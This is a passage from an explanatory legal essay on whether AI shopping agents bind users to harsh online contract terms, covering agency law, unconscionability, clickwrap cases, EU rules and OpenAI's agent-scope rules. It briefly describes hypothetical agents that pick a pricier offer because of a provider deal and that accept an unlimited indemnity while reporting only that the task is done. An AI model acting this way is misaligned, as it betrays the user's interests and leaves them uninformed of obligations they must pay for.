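A human agent also owes duties to the principal, and one who breaks them may have to pay for the harm. The simplest is the duty of obedience, which requires the agent to stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions. An assistant who ignored the $40 limit would breach this duty even if the seller could enforce the renewal.

Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* describes an AI agent asked to find an item for under $500. It finds offers at $450 and $425 and picks the $450 one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the user would probably never learn of the cheaper offer. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but the agent must first disclose the material facts.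 The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect.

The duty of care requires only the competence and diligence that similar agents normally show. A human assistant buying a $29 tool would rarely read the terms of service, but a program can read them in seconds, so courts could reasonably expect more of it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and colleagues, adds that providers who market their products as able to handle complex tasks are claiming advanced competence, which would raise the standard further.

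The duty that matters most for the indemnity is disclosure, which requires an agent to keep the principal informed of relevant facts. Once the agent reads that the user will cover the seller's losses without limit, it should tell the user, preferably before accepting and at the latest before any upload. *AI Agents and the Law* finds that developers have largely trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims do not include loyalty in the legal sense. An agent could answer every question truthfully and never mention the indemnity, because the user would not know to ask about it.

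### Powers of attorney and acts that need express permission

Powers of attorney raise the same difficulty as broad instructions to software. People sign them in general words, often years before anyone uses them, and may be too ill to supervise when the time comes. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many states have enacted, deals with this by listing acts that general words never cover. Section 201 appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) and in the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024). In both states, an agent needs an express grant to do the following:

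- create, amend, revoke or terminate a trust that takes effect during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass property to a surviving co-owner;
- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as the person named in a life insurance policy;
- delegate the agent's authority to someone else;
- waive the principal's right to certain survivor benefits.

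California's version, *Probate Code section 4264*, also covers trusts and gifts. Most of the listed acts give property away or redirect it after death, and the principal gets little or nothing in return. Managing the principal's affairs rarely requires them. An agent with power over "all my affairs" can pay the bills and sell the car, but cannot give the house to a cousin.

The official comments to the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* suggest that authority to make gifts may suit a spouse acting as agent but not an adult child. Whatever the power of attorney says, the Act requires every agent to act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them. A clause excusing the agent from liability does not cover dishonesty or reckless indifference to the principal's interests.

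Adapted to AI agents, this method would produce a list of promises that no general instruction to shop, book or subscribe could cover. It might include:

- covering another party's losses, or guaranteeing someone else's debt, without a cap;
- giving a creditor a claim over the user's property, or conceding a court judgment in advance;
- giving away lasting rights in the user's work or personal data beyond what the service needs;
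- releasing legal claims that the user already has;
- accepting charges that continue after the task and that the seller can raise at will;
- handing the task to another agent.

The second item comes from the Restatement's comment on separate acts, and the ban on delegating the task is copied from the Uniform Act. A user could grant any of these powers by naming it. In the captioning example, "buy captioning software" would not cover the indemnity, but "you may accept unlimited indemnities for uploaded videos" would. Few users would agree to the second instruction if they saw it, which is a good reason to require explicit permission.

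One weakness of the comparison is that people rarely change a beneficiary or set up a trust, so requiring an express grant adds little work, while indemnities and renewals appear in the terms of ordinary websites. If the list covered all of them, an agent could buy almost nothing without special permission, and users would soon grant every power at once during set-up. The list would have to cover only the severe versions, which is the purpose of the words "without a cap".

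A legislature that wrote such a list would also have to leave arbitration off it. In *Kindred Nursing Centers L. P. v. Clark* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a later Kentucky decision that a power of attorney could authorise an arbitration agreement only if it specifically said so. The Court held that this rule violated the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. It rejected the argument that the rule protected the right to a jury trial, since giving up that right is the main feature of arbitration. Abramson, who wrote the opinion that freed Duncan's estate from arbitration, had dissented from the Kentucky rule because it singled out arbitration.

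States may still adopt rules that apply generally. The Restatement's comment on separate acts is such a rule, because it also covers security interests and conceded judgments. The warning in Duncan against lightly inferring authority to give up the right to sue is more open to challenge. A provider can still build an agent that asks the user before accepting arbitration, because the federal Act restricts state law, not a company's product settings.

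### Capacity

Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, any person, even a child, can ordinarily be given the power to bind someone else. If a parent sends a ten-year-old to buy bread on the family's account, the parent has to pay. The child's age affects only what the child might owe. Limiting that liability protects the child, and the law has no need to cancel the sale, because it binds the parent, who chose the child for the errand. People sometimes argue that an AI agent cannot contract for a user because it lacks legal capacity, but this would be a bad argument if the agent were human.

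Under section 3.04, an individual principal can act through an agent to the extent that the principal could act in person when the agent acts. In most of the US, people under 18 can cancel most of their contracts, with exceptions such as contracts for necessities, so a fifteen-year-old who sent an agent to buy captions could cancel the purchase. Because capacity is judged when the agent acts, a user who gives an agent standing instructions at seventeen probably has full capacity for a purchase it makes the day after they turn eighteen.

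Countries differ on whether a minor can ratify an agent's unauthorised purchase once they are an adult. In the US, as DeMott explains, the principal needs legal capacity only when ratifying. English and Scots law also require capacity at the time of the agent's act. A seventeen-year-old whose agent bought a $240 plan without permission could therefore ratify it at eighteen in the US, but not in England. In this case the American rule is better for the young user, who may want to keep a good deal.

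Adults who lose capacity present a harder problem, because their agents can keep working unsupervised. Under section 3.08, a principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. The loss affects a seller only if the seller has similar notice. A written document can preserve the authority, as Duncan's power of attorney did after her stroke. A shopping agent's settings page is unlikely to count as such a document.

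Suppose a user tells an agent to keep the household's subscriptions running, and later develops dementia. A human assistant would eventually notice. A program might have months of confused messages in its chat history, but it is unclear whether a court would treat them as notice of the user's condition. Some legal defences for impaired adults also depend on whether the other party had reason to know of the impairment, which an agent may hide from sellers. A seller might hear the user's confusion over the phone, but would see no sign of it in a well-formed order from software. Delegation could therefore weaken a protection that the user would have had when dealing with the seller directly.

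An unreliable agent differs from a party without legal capacity, although both make commitments they do not understand. Rules on capacity protect vulnerable people from their own bargains by letting them cancel, and a program has no property or interests to protect. The user does, but the user is a competent adult who chose the software. If courts treated unreliability as incapacity, users could cancel any purchase an AI agent made, including good ones that had become inconvenient. An order for 500 subscriptions should still make a seller doubt the agent's authority, and an agent's known tendency to skip the terms could show that whoever deployed it was careless.

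### Whether agency law fits software at all

Many lawyers reject the comparison with a human assistant. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, states that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". The Restatement's commentary takes the same position, and the legal scholars Bellia, Bayern and Chesterman have doubted that agency law fits software. The basic reason is that an agent, by definition, has to consent to the relationship and then owes duties under it, while a program can neither consent nor pay damages.

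*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that giving software legal personality would not solve everything. One company trains the model, another may host it and set its standing instructions, a developer adds further prompts, and the user then makes a request. The developer's instructions can override the user's for safety. The paper concludes that no such system can give one user undivided loyalty, and that a system that did would carry out illegal or harmful orders. It also shows that the roles can change with the product. Someone who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight is at most the airline's customer, and the agent does not represent them. Likewise, an assistant built into the captioning site would be the seller's agent.

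Shared control of an AI agent is a serious objection to treating it as loyal, but a much weaker objection to limits on its authority. A human buyer acting for a client may also have to follow an employer's compliance rules or a professional code, but the client's $40 limit still applies.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and economics to identify problems rather than to settle liability. In one example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back, or whether it may delegate to other agents. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and lawsuits, the usual remedies for wayward human agents, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

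Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept that courts should not apply agency law directly to software. They treat the law as a specification for engineers, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They would use the programming interfaces between an agent and a seller's systems to restrict what the agent can do. They would also train models to be loyal, and have agents explain their actions so that users can correct or prevent them. For the captioning purchase, a developer following this approach might build an agent that recognises an uncapped indemnity and shows it to the user before checkout. But a specification is not legally binding, so if the developer leaves that feature out, the user who receives the legal bill still needs a rule that a court will apply against the seller.

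Parts of agency law can supply that rule even if software never counts as an agent, because they depend only on the user and the seller.

| Rule | What it depends on | Does it survive if software cannot be an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actual authority | What the user's words and conduct reasonably allowed | Yes, as a way to interpret the instruction, if courts apply it by analogy |
| Apparent authority | The user's conduct and the seller's reasonable belief | Mostly, since the definition covers "an agent or other actor" |
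| Ratification | The user's knowledge and approval | In substance, though perhaps under another name |
| Loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure | Someone who can owe a duty and pay for breaking it | Only as design goals, or as duties of a person or company |
| The principal's capacity | The user's age and mental state | Yes, in full |

A seller might fail to show that a user ratified terms accepted by software, because the software may not count as an agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about an unsolicited text message, in which the court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not an agent. The seller could still use the same evidence, that the user knew the terms and kept using the service, to argue that the user had accepted them directly.

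Of the remaining protections, the limits on authority are the most useful to the captioning user, but also the easiest to remove. A provider could add a sentence to its set-up screen in which the user authorises the agent to accept any seller's terms. The seller would then argue that the agent had actual authority to accept the indemnity, and a court that read the sentence literally would agree. The Kentucky court read Duncan's equally broad words narrowly, but it could rely on specific clauses about money and medical care. A single general sentence on a set-up screen would give a court less support for a narrow reading, and without a rule like section 201, the court might have no basis in agency law for protecting the user.

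## The view that unfair or unexpected terms should fail, whoever accepted them

A court can refuse to enforce a contract term even when the agent had authority to accept the contract. Judges did this for human shoppers long before software could buy anything, mostly with standard forms that customers had not read and could not change. On this view, the captioning user did make a contract, and the question is whether any customer should have to honour its clauses on renewal, indemnity, changes and arbitration.

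This approach spares judges from deciding whether software can be an agent, or what a sentence on a set-up screen authorised. It gives people who delegate the same protection as people who click for themselves, which answers the objection that no one should gain extra protection by delegating. It also puts the burden on the seller, who wrote the indemnity and can fix it for every customer by changing one document, whereas each customer's agent would have to notice it separately.

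Sellers reply that the price reflects the terms. A captioning company that has to pay for copyright claims over its customers' videos will charge more for captions, and the customer knows better than the company what is in the video. That is a good reason to make customers who upload pirated films indemnify the company, but a poor reason for an unlimited indemnity that also covers groundless complaints and the company's own mistakes. Courts therefore need a way to tell acceptable standard terms from unacceptable ones.

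### From adhesion to reasonable expectations

In 1943 the law professor Friedrich Kessler argued that freedom of contract had come to mean something different for large firms than for their customers. A firm that sells to thousands of people on one form sets the rules for all of them, and customers cannot avoid those rules by shopping around if the firm has a monopoly or its competitors use the same clauses. Open Casebook's *Contract as a Principle of Order*, an introduction to contract law that takes up this argument, says such firms can "legislate by contract". Kessler wanted judges to admit that they were protecting the weaker side. Many had instead been reaching fair results by finding ambiguities in the wording, which encouraged firms to write the same clause more clearly.

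Karl Llewellyn, chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code (a model statute on commercial dealings), wrote in 1960 that customers agree specifically to the few terms they discussed and to the general type of deal. They also give "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, as long as its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut what the parties discussed. This describes delegation to software quite well. The captioning user chose captions, a weekend and a price limit, and left everything else to others. An ordinary clause on which state's law applies would bind the user. The renewal is doubtful because it undercuts the offer of a single month, and the indemnity binds only if a court finds it reasonable.

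*Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski) concludes that courts should apply blanket assent and the other traditional limits on standard forms to online terms just as they do to paper ones. *Castles in the Air* (Meiklejohn 1994) objects that blanket assent is intuitively appealing but "lacks empirical support". The objection has some force, because nobody asks customers what they think they are agreeing to. But a court has to give the click some meaning, and it is even less plausible that customers mean to agree to every possible term.

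Todd Rakoff proposed a stricter rule in 1983. Courts would normally enforce the terms that customers see and shop for, such as the price, but would presume the rest unenforceable unless the firm could justify replacing the ordinary legal rule. In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1995), a reprint of his 1983 essay, Rakoff explains that firms use standard forms partly to stabilise their dealings with outsiders and partly to serve their own hierarchies. For example, a uniform form lets head office control what its sales staff can promise, which has little to do with what customers want. The captioning company would therefore have to justify its indemnity. AI agents could complicate the rule, since they may compare clauses that no person would look at as easily as they compare prices.

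Section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts is the closest American law has come to adopting these ideas. It excludes a term from the agreement if one party has reason to believe that the other would not have agreed had they known the form contained it. Under the official comment, a court may infer that the party had reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, takes away the substance of terms the parties expressly agreed to, or defeats the main purpose of the deal.

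Barnes (2007) explains in *Toward a Fairer Model of Consumer Assent to Standard Form Contracts* that most courts have rejected or sidelined the rule because it conflicts with the traditional duty to read. Arizona is the main exception, largely in insurance cases. Barnes argues that the rule fits contract law's usual focus on outward signs of agreement, because a seller who has reason to know that customers would refuse a term cannot reasonably treat their clicks as agreement to it. The result for the captioning indemnity would depend largely on evidence about customers. If most of them kept their subscriptions after the company explained the clause in plain words, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect them to refuse it.

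Under section 9 of a newer restatement on consumer contracts, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Performance*, a standard term that contradicts or unreasonably limits a business's earlier promise does not cancel that promise. If the captioning site had advertised "one month, no commitment", the user could rely on those words against the annual renewal. But if it had advertised only "$29 for a month", the seller would answer that the user did get a month at that price.

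Some lawyers think this asks too little of sellers. In a 2013 book, Margaret Jane Radin argued that mass-market forms are only "purported contracts", because customers neither bargain over them nor freely choose them. Feldman (2014), in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*, replies that Radin revives a discredited theory that contracts depend on what people privately intended, and that courts already have doctrines for abusive terms. Feldman also notes that about 99 per cent of contracts consist largely of standard forms, so a rule that voided them would disrupt nearly all consumer trade. That is a good reason to keep the forms without justifying every clause in them.

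### Unconscionability and the furniture store

Feldman and most American courts rely on unconscionability, a doctrine that lets a judge refuse to enforce a contract or term that was grossly unfair when the parties made it. Under section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the judge can refuse to enforce the whole contract, enforce the rest without the offending clause, or limit the clause to prevent injustice. The section covers sales of goods, but courts apply the same doctrine to other contracts. These options suit the captioning user better than agency law does, because an unauthorised acceptance usually puts the whole deal in doubt, whereas a judge can strike out the indemnity and keep the rest of the captioning contract in force.

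Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties came to the contract, including hidden wording and the lack of any real alternative. Substantive unconscionability concerns the harshness of the term itself. Most courts require some of both before they refuse to enforce a term, and in California a great deal of one can make up for a small amount of the other. Courts in a few states, including Washington, will strike out a term for harshness alone.

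The best-known case is Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1965. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on instalments from the store since 1957. In 1962 she bought a stereo for about $515 and soon missed payments. By then she had paid about $1,400 towards purchases of about $1,800. A clause in the store's form spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. The store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957.

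Suppose a customer still owes $20 on a bed and then buys a $500 stereo. Under the store's clause, a payment of $52 takes $2 off the bed debt and $50 off the stereo debt. After nine such payments, the customer has paid $468 but still owes $2 on the bed, so the store can still take it. If payments went to the oldest debt first, the first $20 would have paid off the bed.

The court defined unconscionability as an absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It did not decide whether Williams's contract met that test, and sent the case back to the trial court to find the facts. The store knew she lived on $218 a month and had noted the figure on the back of the contract. The dissenting judge urged caution because stores that sell on credit to poor customers take a risk and expect their prices to reflect it.

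Williams's obligation was open-ended because each new purchase put her earlier ones at risk again. An AI agent that checked only whether the stereo's instalments fitted her budget would have missed this. To notice it, the agent would have needed to see her earlier contracts with the store and work out how a new purchase affected goods already in her home.

The captioning renewal would be hard to challenge as unconscionable if the seller disclosed it clearly, because $240 a year is an ordinary price and the user can cancel. The indemnity is easier to challenge because the seller put it behind a link, offered it without negotiation, and exposed a customer paying $29 to unlimited liability. But a judge might well enforce it only for losses caused by videos that the user had no right to upload.

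### Terms that leave the future to one side

The captioning user's obligations can also grow without any new purchase, because the seller may change the terms by giving notice. Courts accept some unilateral modification clauses. A service with no end date needs some way to update its terms, and customers who can leave freely have some protection. The clause becomes a problem when it lets the seller escape its own promises or change the terms without notice.

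A promise is illusory if the person making it remains free to ignore it. Blockbuster, the video rental company, could change its online terms whenever it liked, and changes took effect as soon as it posted them. In Harris v Blockbuster (2009), a federal court in Texas found that nothing stopped the company from applying a change to a dispute that had already arisen. Its promise to arbitrate was therefore illusory, so its customers did not have to arbitrate. The Texas Supreme Court had upheld an employer's arbitration programme in 2002 because the employer had to announce changes in advance and could not apply them to disputes it already knew about. The captioning clause probably passes this test if the seller has to give real notice of changes and they apply only to the future.

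A change in terms can also fail because customers weren't properly notified. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone company had not bound a customer by posting new terms on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. Companies now usually send an email, and the court has had to decide whether the new terms bind customers who don't read it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026) concerned small tracking devices that stalkers had allegedly used to follow the plaintiffs. In October 2023 Tile emailed new terms to all account holders and said that using its app after 26 November would count as accepting them. One plaintiff, Melissa Broad, found the email in a spam folder in January 2024. Another, Jane Doe, never knew about the email, and opened the app in March to look for an alleged stalker's tracker. The court held that both had accepted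 the new terms.

The judges reasoned that people who register an email address should expect updates there, and that this message had a clear subject line and a visible link. They faulted Tile for not also showing a pop-up in the app. Tile had promised in its earlier terms not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section without express agreement, but the court treated opening the app after the warning as express agreement. A trial judge had found the arbitration clause in the earlier terms partly unconscionable, but the new terms left every issue to an arbitrator, including whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. The decision is not binding precedent, and the judges added that mass email would not be enough in every case.

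Five months later the same court decided Rickes v Thermo Fisher the other way. The employer had emailed an arbitration agreement to Scott Rickes's work address four times. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that employees who did not opt out within 45 days were deemed to have agreed. Duane Morris' *You've Got Email* (2026) reports that there was no evidence Rickes had opened the emails, and that the court would not treat his continued employment as consent. Doe had not read her email either, so knowledge alone does not explain the different results. One difference is that Tile had named a specific act, opening the app, which Doe then did, while Rickes only went on working.

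If later courts follow the Tile decision, agents could easily accept new terms. Suppose the captioning user lets the agent log in and caption each new video. The seller emails a price rise to the address the agent entered at checkout, and the agent logs in again the next morning. The seller would argue that this log-in counted as acceptance. The user might learn of the change only from a bank statement.

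### The European rules

European consumer law relies less on what customers knew. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers terms that a business did not individually negotiate with a consumer. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties that disadvantages the consumer. The main consequence, according to Lombardi (2026) in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, is that an unfair term does not bind the consumer under article 6(1). The rest of the contract continues if it can work without the term. The business must also write its terms in plain, intelligible language.

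The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that bind consumers to terms they had no real chance to read beforehand, those that let the seller change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, and some that force consumers into arbitration. Judges must consider unfairness when they have the necessary facts, even if the consumer does not raise it. They cannot assess whether the price was fair if the seller stated it plainly, so the directive would probably not help a user who found $240 too expensive, though it would help considerably against the indemnity.

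The directive treats a term as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence it. That remains true of the indemnity if an agent only reads it, but might not if the agent bargains over it. If a future agent persuaded the captioning company to cap the indemnity at $5,000, the user would have a better term, but the company could argue that the parties had negotiated the clause and that the directive no longer protected the user against it.

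The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also lets EU consumers undo many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for most goods and when the contract is made for services. If the seller does not tell consumers about this right, they get up to 12 more months. Since June 2026, sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where they made the sale. The right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for fixed dates and downloads that the consumer agreed to start at once, acknowledging that this would end the right.

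The user could withdraw from a captioning subscription bought on a Friday at any time in the next two weeks. If they had asked for the service to start immediately, they would owe for the days before they withdrew, about $2 for two days of a $29 monthly subscription. This right suits delegated purchases well because a user can look at what the agent bought and cancel it without proving wrongdoing. American law has no general equivalent for online sales.

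The right to withdraw is less useful against obligations that appear later. The captioning plan renews after a month, when the 14-day withdrawal period has passed. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer whose free trial turns into a paid subscription gets only one withdrawal period, unless the seller failed to explain clearly at the start that payment would follow. A music company's claim over an uploaded song may arrive even later, and withdrawing might not cancel liability for a video the service had already processed.

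### What the customer could see on the screen

American courts protect consumers at an earlier stage by asking whether the customer agreed to the terms at all. Several 2026 rulings depended on the layout of a single page. In the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), Michael Dahdah used a website that estimates refinancing costs and refers people to lenders. Small print under a large green "Calculate" button stated that clicking it meant consent to the site's linked terms. Rocket, an affiliated lender, later called him at least eight times in four days, although he had put his number on a Do Not Call registry. He sued, and Rocket relied on the arbitration clause in the website's terms.

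The judges drew four questions from earlier cases:

- whether the page was cluttered;
- how close the notice was to the button;
- whether its size or colour drew attention;
- whether the customer would expect a continuing relationship with the business.

The judges called the question close and accepted that the small print was a legitimate concern. But the page was simple, the notice sat directly below the button, and the link was bright blue, so they held that Dahdah had agreed to arbitrate.

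In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit held that a video subscriber was not bound by the service's terms. Zeus had put the link to them in small grey type beneath two large red buttons, among details about age limits and renewal. The majority thought a reasonably careful person would miss the link, but the dissenting judge thought such a person could not have missed it. Goldman observes in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation* that neither opinion cited evidence of what ordinary users notice.

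In *Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over fees on a cash-advance app, a judge in the Middle District of Pennsylvania enforced one set of terms but not an earlier one. In 2019 the customers had pressed "continue" on a screen that linked to terms without stating which action would count as acceptance. The judge held that this screen did not bind them. In 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, two of the three remaining plaintiffs used the app again and saw a different screen, which displayed the full terms and, above the "I agree" button, a line mentioning arbitration and the waiver of class actions. Both clicked the button. Because the new terms covered past disputes, the judge sent their existing claims to arbitration, but let the third plaintiff continue in court. An agent requesting a cash advance through such an app could click the same button and so move its user's lawsuit out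 of court.

Whether a buyer is bound can also depend on the type of purchase. Proskauer describes a 2025 case, Cody v. Jill Acquisition, in which a shopper bought clothes through a guest checkout. The layout resembled others that courts had upheld, but the shopper was not bound, because someone who does not open an account is less likely to expect lasting terms. A California case that the Sixth Circuit discussed is even closer to the captioning purchase. Customers of JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service, paid $5 for a seven-day trial that then renewed automatically. The state court applied California's stricter standards for automatic renewals and found the notice too inconspicuous. A user who wants captioning for one weekend could make a similar argument.

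An agent that reads the page's code, or receives the order as structured data, finds a small grey link as easily as a large blue one. In these cases, font size and clutter are weak evidence of whether the buyer or the agent had notice of the terms.

### Whether there is surprise when software reads every word

Suppose the agent reads all the captioning terms in a second and understands them, which agents may not do in practice. The seller would then argue that the terms surprised nobody. Macneil (1984) wrote that no one can honestly say consumers ought to read such long documents. That was persuasive when reading took an evening and the purchase cost $29, but software removes most of that work. Warkentine, in *Beyond Unconscionability*, would judge unbargained terms by whether the customer gave "knowing assent". A seller could say that acceptance by a program that has read every clause is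 about as knowing as assent to a standard form has ever been.

The seller could add that it had nothing left to disclose, since printing the indemnity in red capitals would not have changed what the agent knew. If the agent failed to mention the clause to its user, the fault lies on the buyer's side, and the seller should not lose its contract for that.

The user's answer is that they knew nothing about the indemnity they have to pay. A human agent's knowledge often counts as the principal's partly because the agent must pass it on, but a program owes no such duty. It may read the indemnity, accept it and report only that the captions are ready. The Eleventh Circuit also quoted an earlier ruling that notice must be suited to the reasonably prudent user, "not to the expert user". If the agent's reading counted as the user's, courts would hold an ordinary shopper to the standard of an expert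 who reads every line.

Counting the agent's reading as the user's own would also weaken protections that people already have. Courts generally treat actual knowledge of the terms as a substitute for conspicuous notice. A page like the one in the Zeus case, which would not bind someone who clicked by hand, would then bind someone who sent an agent. Sellers could gain by making their terms hard for people to see and easy for software to find.

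The user has the better argument on severe terms, because a term remains a surprise until the person who will bear the obligation learns of it. If the agent says "this site requires you to cover its legal costs without limit" and the user tells it to go ahead, the user can hardly complain of surprise later. If the agent reads the term but does not mention it, the user is no better informed. The seller's argument is stronger for routine terms, such as a clause on governing law, because people delegate so that they do not have to hear about these. Since sellers cannot see what an agent reports, a seller that wants to rely on an unusual term could require the user to confirm it personally.

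A user who knows every term may still have no choice. Dauer (1972), in *Contracts of Adhesion in Light of the Bargain Hypothesis*, observed that form contracts often remove both the "knowledge and choice" that real assent requires. An agent can supply the knowledge, but if all twelve captioning sites demand the same uncapped indemnity, it still has to accept the clause or go without captions, as in the situation Kessler described. But according to the official comment to section 2-302, the section aims to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to reallocate risks because one side had more bargaining power. A customer who knew of a harsh term and had nowhere else to go therefore has to show oppression, which is harder than showing that the business had more bargaining power.

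Agents could also give users more choice. An agent that can read twelve sets of terms can pick the site without the indemnity, and if enough buyers used such agents, sellers would have a reason to improve their terms. But if an agent saw a site with fair terms and chose another to save $3, the seller it chose could argue that the user had a meaningful choice and made it badly.

The main rules therefore respond differently to an agent that reads the terms.

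| Rule | Effect if the agent read the term but did not tell the user |
|---|---|
| Notice on the screen | Disputed; the user may lose the protection if the agent's knowledge counts as theirs |
| Section 211(3) | Small, because the rule depends on what the seller had reason to believe about the customer |
| Unconscionability based on surprise | Weaker claim if the agent's knowledge counts as the user's |
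| Unconscionability based on lack of choice | None if every seller uses the term; weaker claim if the agent passed over a better offer |
| EU rules on unfair terms | Little, unless the agent also negotiated the term |
| EU right of withdrawal | None |

### Late, costly and uneven relief

A court can protect the user only after something has gone wrong, often years later. Dahdah received his unwanted calls in June 2022, and by January 2026 the courts had decided only that an arbitrator should hear his claim. The lawsuit against Cleo began in June 2023, and in May 2026 the judge was still deciding where the claims should be heard. Proskauer reports that Cleo has since appealed the ruling on the one plaintiff who stayed in court.

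Most small claims are never brought because a lawsuit costs too much. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240, since an hour or two of advice could cost more than that. Class actions spread the cost over many customers, but the captioning terms ban them. California's courts treated most such bans in consumer contracts as unconscionable until 2011, when the US Supreme Court held in AT&T Mobility v Concepcion that federal arbitration law overrides that rule. The indemnity could involve a sum large enough to justify hiring a lawyer, but the user would then be paying to defend a claim arising from a $29 purchase.

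Whether a term binds the customer also depends on the court. In January 2026 Pennsylvania's highest court set aside a ruling that had required online sellers to state on the screen itself that customers were giving up a jury trial. The judge in the Cleo case therefore treated the stricter test as no longer good law. Within days, Montgomery McCracken's *The Chilutti Test Returns* (2026) reported that the state's intermediate appeals court had adopted the test again. That court applied similar reasoning to another online checkout in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pennsylvania Courts Raise the Bar for Clickwrap Arbitration Clauses* (2026). Some federal judges think the Federal Arbitration Act forbids such a special notice rule, as Babst Calland's *Cue Lee Corso* explains. The same click in Pittsburgh may therefore bind a customer in federal court but not in state court, and a developer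 cannot easily write rules for an agent that account for both.

Arbitration can prevent judges from deciding whether a contract is fair. Under a long-standing federal rule that the Middle District of Pennsylvania applied to Cleo's customers, people who want to avoid arbitration must challenge the arbitration clause itself, not just the contract around it. A captioning user who argued only that the indemnity was unconscionable would have to make that argument to an arbitrator. If the terms also let the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, as Tile's did, a judge might decide almost nothing.

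An arbitrator can still refuse to enforce the indemnity. But the hearing is usually private and the decision does not bind the seller in other customers' cases, so the seller can keep the clause in its contracts. Customers who receive a legal bill under it may pay because they do not know that a court or an arbitrator might have struck it out.

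## The view that the agent should stop and ask: developers' rules for their models

If the captioning agent had paused before clicking to accept and described the indemnity clause, the user could have picked another site within a minute instead of having to fight the clause later in court or arbitration. Companies that develop AI models have written rules about when an agent should pause like this. These rules probably affect far more purchases than the law of unconscionability does, because few customers sue over a $29 subscription.

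Asking combines what the agent knows with what the user knows. The agent can read the indemnity, but it does not know whether the video contains a hit song or how much risk the user would accept. The user knows both but has not seen the clause. The seller may benefit too, because a user who knowingly agrees to the clause loses most grounds for arguing later that it was a surprise or that the agent had no authority to accept it.

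A badly worded question can leave the user worse off than no question. If the agent asks only "Buy captions for $29?" and the user taps yes, the seller can argue that the user personally approved the purchase and all the terms attached to it. The agent therefore has to read the terms before asking, and mention the indemnity in its question.

### OpenAI's agreed scope

The most detailed public rules for agents are in the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on websites. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant who works within limits agreed with a client.

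Under the Spec, an agent may act alone only within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much money, time and data it may use, and when it must pause for approval. The product's design can set the scope, or the agent can propose one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, three hotel nights and local transport it plans to book, along with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this is right. The user had not mentioned a budget, so the question addresses the gap in the instruction that could cost the most. But the proposal leaves out whether the bookings are refundable.

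OpenAI also wants the scope recorded in a form that software can check. Its sample record has fields for the allowed tools, limits on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any additional details. For the captioning purchase, the maximum cost would be $40 and the latest time Sunday night. None of the specific fields covers contract terms, so "no unlimited indemnities" would have to go under additional details. A program can reliably compare $29 with $40, but it takes a model to decide whether a paragraph of legal text breaks an instruction written in ordinary words.

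Each scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. The timer prevents an agent from working indefinitely, but it does not end contracts the agent has made. Suppose the captioning agent plans to cancel the subscription once the user has finished with it. If the timer runs out on Sunday night before the agent has cancelled, the $240 renewal goes ahead. To avoid this, the agent has to cancel right after the purchase or ask for more time.

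The agent may not leave its scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, the annual captioning plan costs $240, which is $20 a month instead of $29. An agent that expects the user to need captions again may suggest the annual plan, but may not buy it. This rule is stricter than agency law, which allows incidental steps. The strictness makes sense because software can misjudge what a user wants and repeat the mistake for thousands of people.

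OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor the developers who build on its models can switch it off, but they can agree to a wider scope. For example, a shopping app might instruct the model to accept any seller's terms. If the user never saw that instruction, it arguably fails OpenAI's requirement that both sides understand the scope. The answer is less clear if the user clicked past it during set-up. Such a general sentence weakens the user's position in agency law, and it could weaken this protection too.

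### Lasting side effects

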